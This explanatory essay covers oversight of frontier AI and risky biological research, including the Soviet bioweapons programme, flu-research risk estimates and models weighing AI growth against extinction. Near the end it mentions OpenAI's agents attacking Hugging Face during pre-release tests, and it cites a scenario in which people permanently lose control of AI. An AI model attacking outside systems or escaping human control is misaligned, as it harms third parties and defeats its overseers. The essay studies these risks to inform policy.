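A country can stop companies from escaping a rule by applying it to everything sold there, wherever the seller is based. Hassabis's tests would eventually cover any frontier model offered to American users. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would impose safety duties on every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety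 And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said when the duties will start or which models they will cover. If the duties were heavy, a company might leave a market of Australia's size, but it would be far more reluctant to leave the American or European market.

Restricting market access works only on people who want to sell something. A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible usually wants grants and publications, so funders and journals have more influence over it than customs officers do. Kahn notes that a government building an AI model for its own armed forces would not care about access to American customers.

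Treaties could cover such governments, but only if they join. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris call, a declaration on AI safety. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go badly wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

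### States that break their own rules

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when powerful countries join a treaty but nobody checks on them. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the official keepers of its documents. Yet soon after signing it in 1972, the Soviet government began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as an ordinary producer of vaccines and medicines and did make some.

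Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left in 1992, told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme at its height. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he describes a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Other specialists doubt some of his claims about particular weapons, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also found that the programme was vast.

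Western governments had been suspicious since the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, but their hosts had prepared cover stories and kept them out of some areas. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

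Some of the scientists thought they were protecting their country. Alibek writes that he believed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in late 1991. Inspections might have corrected that belief years earlier.

The Convention provided hardly any outside oversight, so this case is weak evidence against such oversight. It left each government to police itself, much as a company does under a voluntary commitment, and gave no way to tell whether anyone was obeying. The treaty was still worth having, because it made biological weapons illegitimate and forced the Soviet Union to hide its programme.

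Inspection might not have exposed everything, since the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. The 1991 visits left many questions open. United Nations inspectors did better in Iraq after the Gulf War because they had wide powers and could compare Iraq's account with its suppliers' records. By 1995 they had found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and the government admitted that it had made biological weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defence and commercial secrets. The Convention still has no body to verify compliance.

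Governments can also abuse their oversight powers. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks predicts that Democrats in Congress will create a federal department to approve AI models, and that officials will use it to make developers suppress opinions they dislike. He says the result would be a "surveillance and censorship state". This is a political opponent's forecast about a law that does not exist. Still, a government that can block any model could demand changes unrelated to safety, and developers would find it hard to refuse.

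Governments can exert this kind of pressure without a licensing law. The American export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no details of the concern. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites two legal scholars who consider this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

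The best protection is probably to write down what officials may do and let someone else review their decisions. Freedom Bunker relays a Reuters report that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill under which the government could block unsafe models and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By contrast, Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, campaigned for a single agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. One agency could act faster in an emergency, but it would do more damage in the wrong hands. Even an honest agency would be a risk if it had early access to every company's models, because foreign spies would have a strong reason to break in.

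### False assurance

Weak oversight can be worse than useless if it convinces people that somebody has dealt with a danger. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, give the example of facial recognition. By 2019 campaigners were calling for a ban on police use of it. Several technology companies then stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation and let the police keep using the technology. Brennan and her colleagues fear a federal AI law that requires a few disclosures and stops states from requiring more.

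Assurance can also increase the number of people exposed to a hazard. The credit-rating firms in Gomez's example gave their top grade to securities backed by risky mortgages, and many investors bought them without looking at the mortgages. If a safety certificate made each use of a product 10% less dangerous, but people trusted the certificate and used the product twice as much, total harm would rise by 80%.

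Many parents must have trusted Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955 because the government had licensed it. Children fell ill within weeks, so the authorities learned that the required safety tests had failed and tightened them. But a rule against engineered pandemics could be useless for decades without anyone noticing, because there would normally be no such pandemic even without the rule.

Overseers can reduce this danger by checking whether a safeguard works instead of whether a company has one. The American plan to test DNA suppliers with simulated attacks does this, and so would a requirement that auditors state what they did not examine. Failing a test also needs to have consequences. In May 2026, Hatheway objected that a bad result under a White House plan for reviewing new models would not necessarily stop a release.

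A weak rule can, however, be the first step towards a stronger one. The US government replaced its 2024 framework for DNA screening with stricter rules two years later, and the earlier version gave it something to build on. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends accepting a proposal that AI executives made to G7 leaders, but bringing governments and civil society into the process and making the results enforceable. The first rule has to leave room for a better one, which a federal law that overrode stricter state laws would not do.

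### Objections to a design and objections to all oversight

Most of these critics want some kind of outside control. Gomez wants guardrails based on evidence, and Brennan and her colleagues want much tougher rules. Even Sacks relies on the courts. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He objects to replacing that liability with a regulatory approval process.

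An objection counts against all oversight only if no change to the oversight's design could meet it. If an industry captures a regulator it funds, the funding can be changed, and a law that requires audits without consequences can be amended to add them. The risk that developers will move to another country is a reason for countries not to regulate alone. Overseers' ignorance is harder to fix, because developers will nearly always know more about their own work than outsiders do. But an overseer doesn't need to know how to build a model to ask for test results or compare a laboratory's records with its purchases.

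The strongest candidate for a general objection to outside oversight is that the state may misuse it. Any regulator strong enough to stop a reckless company could also be used to silence a critic or favour an ally, and no design removes that risk completely. The risk has to be weighed against the power that unregulated developers would hold.

What makes good design difficult is that the answer to one objection often strengthens another.

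| Objection | Possible remedy | What the remedy makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Keep industry money and staff out of standard-setting | The overseer has fewer people who understand the technology |
| Ignorance | Let officials revise the rules quickly | Officials have more discretion to abuse |
| Relocation | Apply the rules to every product sold in the country | Foreign developers may withdraw useful products |
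| State misuse | Divide powers and allow appeals to a court | Emergency decisions take longer |
| False assurance | Test results thoroughly and penalise failure | Compliance costs more, which favours large companies |

Dividing powers also creates more opportunities to block useful projects. The right balance depends on the hazard. Officials have little need for broad discretion over routine DNA orders because they can write clear standards and test suppliers against them. Frontier AI changes too fast for a fixed list of rules, so its overseers will need more discretion, and the public will need stronger checks on how they use it.

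## Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Oversight costs money and slows useful work, so it is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Research is likewise worth doing only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Making insulin and making bird flu more transmissible are both biotechnology, but their benefits and risks have little in common, so no single judgment can cover the whole technology. Better safeguards can also change whether a particular project is worth its risks.

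### A worked example

Suppose a research programme saves 10,000 lives a year but might cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people (both numbers are invented). If the chance of that pandemic is *p* a year, the expected toll is 10,000,000*p* deaths a year. This equals the number of lives saved when *p* is 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.1%.

Suppose that oversight would halve *p* but reduce the benefit by 5%, or 500 lives a year. It would prevent an expected 5,000,000*p* deaths, so it saves more lives than it loses when *p* is above 0.01%. With oversight, the programme saves 9,500 lives a year and breaks even if *p* was 0.19% before being halved.

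Below 0.01%, the programme does best without this oversight. Between 0.01% and 0.1%, it is worth doing either way, but better with oversight. Between 0.1% and 0.19%, it is worth doing only with oversight. Above 0.19%, it should stop unless somebody finds a stronger safeguard.

| Change to the example | Programme without oversight breaks even at | Oversight pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
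| The programme saves only 1,000 lives a year | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| The pandemic kills 100 million people | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Oversight costs 20% of the benefit | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Oversight reduces the risk by only 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A tenfold error matters equally whether it is in the benefit, the death toll or the probability, though it is more likely in some of these than in others. Researchers can often count the lives a programme has saved, and the death toll can't exceed the world's population. But estimates of the probability have differed by a factor of tens of millions for a single type of experiment.

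### How likely is a pandemic from flu research?

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk from making a transmissible, virulent flu virus.

Lipsitch and Inglesby began with American records of four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Earlier models suggested that an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrollable outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. They assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That comes to between 20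 million and 1.6 billion deaths, as corrected in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The expected toll is therefore between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Ron Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam experiments on H5N1, reached a very different answer in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he put the risk at less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced it for his own laboratory's precautions:

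- by a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs
- by 65% because staff were vaccinated against the virus
- by a further 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure

With ten staff, that meant less than one infection in a million years. He also divided his estimate of the chance of an infection spreading by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because of quarantine, and by 2 because the virus spread less well than ordinary flu.

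| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Expected frequency of an escape that spreads | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than once in 33 billion years |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million to 1.6 billion | No estimate, but he calls theirs unrealistic |

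The figures in the first row differ by a factor of about 2,000 and those in the second by 20,000, which multiply to 40 million. Much of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, which together account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the first set of precautions helped, but he considered his figures conservative.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker only about 5 to 8 times less infectious. They also said Fouchier had counted some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. By the statistical rule they cited, the true infection rate could be as high as about 0.15% per laboratory-year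 even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, and that upper limit is close to the rate they had used.

Their strongest point is that Fouchier's precautions work only if the accident happens in his laboratory and somebody notices it. In the CDC's 2014 accidents, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories because they thought it was safe. Quarantine in Rotterdam would not help a technician elsewhere who did not know that a tube contained H5N1.

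A very small estimate is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier overlooked something important and the true risk is 0.01% a year. The overall risk is then at least one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. Experts do overlook things. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it was 15 megatons.

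Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is uncertain too. They admitted that it could be too high, because flu researchers often use safer laboratories than the average in the records, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the laboratory-years counted included other kinds of laboratory and some countries have laxer standards.

The later official assessment, which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out for the US government, fell between the two. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident in this research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States. It also estimated that a laboratory outbreak of an ordinary flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying these figures gives an expected 80 to 80,000 deaths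 a year. The paper doubles the probability to include deliberate misuse, then quadruples it on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens abroad, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide.

Given the benefits and death toll in the worked example, research at the bottom of that range would be well worth doing, and research at the top would not. But oversight that halved the risk while giving up 5% of the benefit would be worthwhile anywhere in the range. So people who disagree about whether the experiments should happen can still agree that somebody should oversee them.

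The US government lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed projects individually, but in 2026 it banned federal funding for the whole category.

### What would the research have to achieve?

A risky project's benefit should be measured against what safer work could achieve with the same money, as Lipsitch and Inglesby argue. If safer flu research would save 9,000 of the 10,000 lives in the example, the risky programme adds only 1,000, and its break-even probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, find a similar rule in the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of research ethics, which permits a risk to life only when safer methods cannot achieve the benefit.

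In *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) argue that funding one kind of research need not take money from the other, because public concern about pandemics might bring in extra money for both. They add that the H5N1 experiments proved that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, which helps people prepare. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that governments had changed their H5N1 preparations as a result.

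Health officials did use the findings. The CDC sent teams to Cambodia after H5N1 samples there showed mutations identified in the ferret experiments. But nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than others, and the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the mutations that officials look for.

Fouchier argues that viruses made to spread among ferrets may be harmless to people, but this also weakens the case for making them. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such viruses are dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter as large, but officials who relied on the ferret results would target the wrong strain three times out of four.

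### Benefits already achieved

Biotechnology can have enormous benefits. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year, and many of those vaccines relied on genetic engineering. That is an average of 1.2 million deaths prevented per month, which gives a rough idea of how many more people would have died if the vaccines had arrived a month later. The estimate comes from a model of what would have happened without vaccines, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower.

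The best evidence for a benefit from AI comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. If a country that screens a million women a year waited another year to adopt the system, it would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, and these results do not show how many lives the system saves.

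Neither benefit depended on the most dangerous work in its field. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines without making bird flu more transmissible, and the Swedish system reads X-rays but cannot write software or attack another company's servers. A rule that delayed only frontier models or gain-of-function experiments would not have delayed the vaccines or the Swedish system, although a badly drafted rule might have.

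### Jones's model of growth and extinction

For frontier AI, most of the expected benefit is still in the future, so economists have to assume its size. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The model has four main quantities:

- *g*, the yearly growth in consumption that the AI brings
- *δ*, the yearly chance that it ends human life
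- *T*, the number of years for which society runs it
- *v*, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption

After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>*gT*</sup> and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>. Another year brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of *δv*, so society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when *v* = *g*/*δ*.

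Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and care less about extra consumption. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on *γ*, a parameter that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When *γ* is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, even with infinite wealth.

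| | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1, *δ* = 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| *γ* = 2, *δ* = 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| *γ* = 3, *δ* = 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| Any of these *γ*, *δ* = 2% | 0 | None | None |

The main result is that the answer is extremely sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% can change the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, because *g*/*δ* falls to 5, below the starting value of *v*. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up".

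Jones finds that large risks can become bearable if AI greatly reduces mortality. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not lose value in this way. Longer lives can also be compared directly with the lives that AI puts at risk. Someone with 40 years left who could expect 80 with AI, and who cared only about the number of years, would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. This conclusion depends heavily on a medical benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

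### Models that include delay

Jones's simple model treats the danger as fixed, so waiting cannot make the AI safer. Houlden added pauses to the model in the online essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them, so launching it immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

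Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. As a simplified example, suppose that 2.5% of people die each year and that each year of research cuts the launch risk by a fifth, starting from 20%. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%, which outweighs the loss of the 2.5% of people who die before they can benefit. The fourth year brings a gain of only about 2.3%, which is less than the 2.5% lost, so the best delay is three years. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years. If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, which favours an early launch unless the initial risk is so high that launching never makes sense.

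These results depend on counting only people alive now. Bostrom notes that when future generations also count, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The 170,000 daily deaths count against delay only to the extent that AI would have prevented them.

Bostrom often favours building a very capable system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers can learn more from the real system. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during pre-release tests, so a developer that pauses before deployment may already be running a dangerous system.

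In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what happens when a regulator limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the total delay. In his main scenario, AI developed at full speed would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The regulator limits the delay to 12 months so that a rival does not catch up.

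Gan proposes putting all of a company's computing power into safety research first, then developing the models along the original path. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so after a year the company can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get none of that value in the first two years.

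If the scenario is roughly right, that is a very good trade. But the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If a month of research provides less than about 57% of the protection he assumes, no policy can stay within both limits.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Even if the benefits outweigh the risks overall, both may be unfairly distributed. The owners of an AI company receive its profits, and a virologist gets the credit for a discovery, but a catastrophe could harm anyone. Sam Weiss Evans wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that groups who have benefited less from past research often suffer most of its harmful effects. A pandemic that began in a wealthy country's laboratory would probably be deadliest in places with few hospitals.

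People also have different reasons to gamble. In Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption and would accept more risk than rich people to get it. Someone who is seriously ill may reasonably want a cure sooner than a healthy 20-year-old. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. A developer's willingness to share the danger is therefore poor evidence that the danger is acceptable to everyone else.

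Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a pandemic or an AI takeover. But getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and requiring it would also prohibit driving and flying, which put bystanders at some risk. Delay also harms people who did not consent to it, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary vaccine research can meet this standard if poor countries get the vaccines. A secret experiment for one company's profit could not, even if its expected value were positive. Decisions by accountable governments are an imperfect substitute for consent, and they work badly for people in other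 countries, who have no vote.

Expected value is a good guide to small risks that society takes many times, because the gains and losses roughly average out, but it is a worse guide to a catastrophe that people could not recover from. In Bostrom's simplest model, a technology with a 96% chance of killing everyone still increases average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would think this justifies a company in developing it. Bostrom treats the calculation as a starting point, and his later models reduce the value of very long lives.

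To justify imposing a small chance of catastrophe, a technology's expected benefits must exceed its expected harms, but that is not enough. The developer should also show that this holds even under pessimistic estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and that no safer method would achieve most of the benefit. The people at risk should have some say through a body that the developer does not control.

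### Building protection first

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Sandberg traces the idea to Bostrom and starts from the worry that, as long as science continues, somebody will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. If so, a ban may only delay a technology, but society can still influence which technologies arrive first. In Sandberg's hypothetical example, inventing vaccines before long sea voyages began could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

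He distinguishes between safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and substitutes, which replace it. In biotechnology, DNA screening is a safety technology, faster vaccine production is a defence, and a study using harmless parts of a virus can be a substitute for one using the whole virus. In AI, methods for monitoring agents are a safety technology, software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them is a defence, and narrow medical models can be substitutes for a more dangerous general model.

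Better protection can make a risky project worthwhile. Suppose that faster vaccines would cut the death toll in the worked example from 10 million to 2 million, raising the break-even probability from 0.1% to 0.5%. If *p* is 0.2%, the research does more harm than good now but would be worth doing once the vaccines exist, so researchers should wait. If *p* is 0.05%, the research is already worthwhile, and waiting would result in a net 5,000 additional deaths a year. It would then be better to continue the research while developing the vaccines.

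It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective, because many are also dual-use. Sandberg also points out that people seldom know about a new technology when they could influence it most. Companies have little commercial reason to build defences against a pandemic that may never come, so governments or charities will probably have to pay for much of this work.
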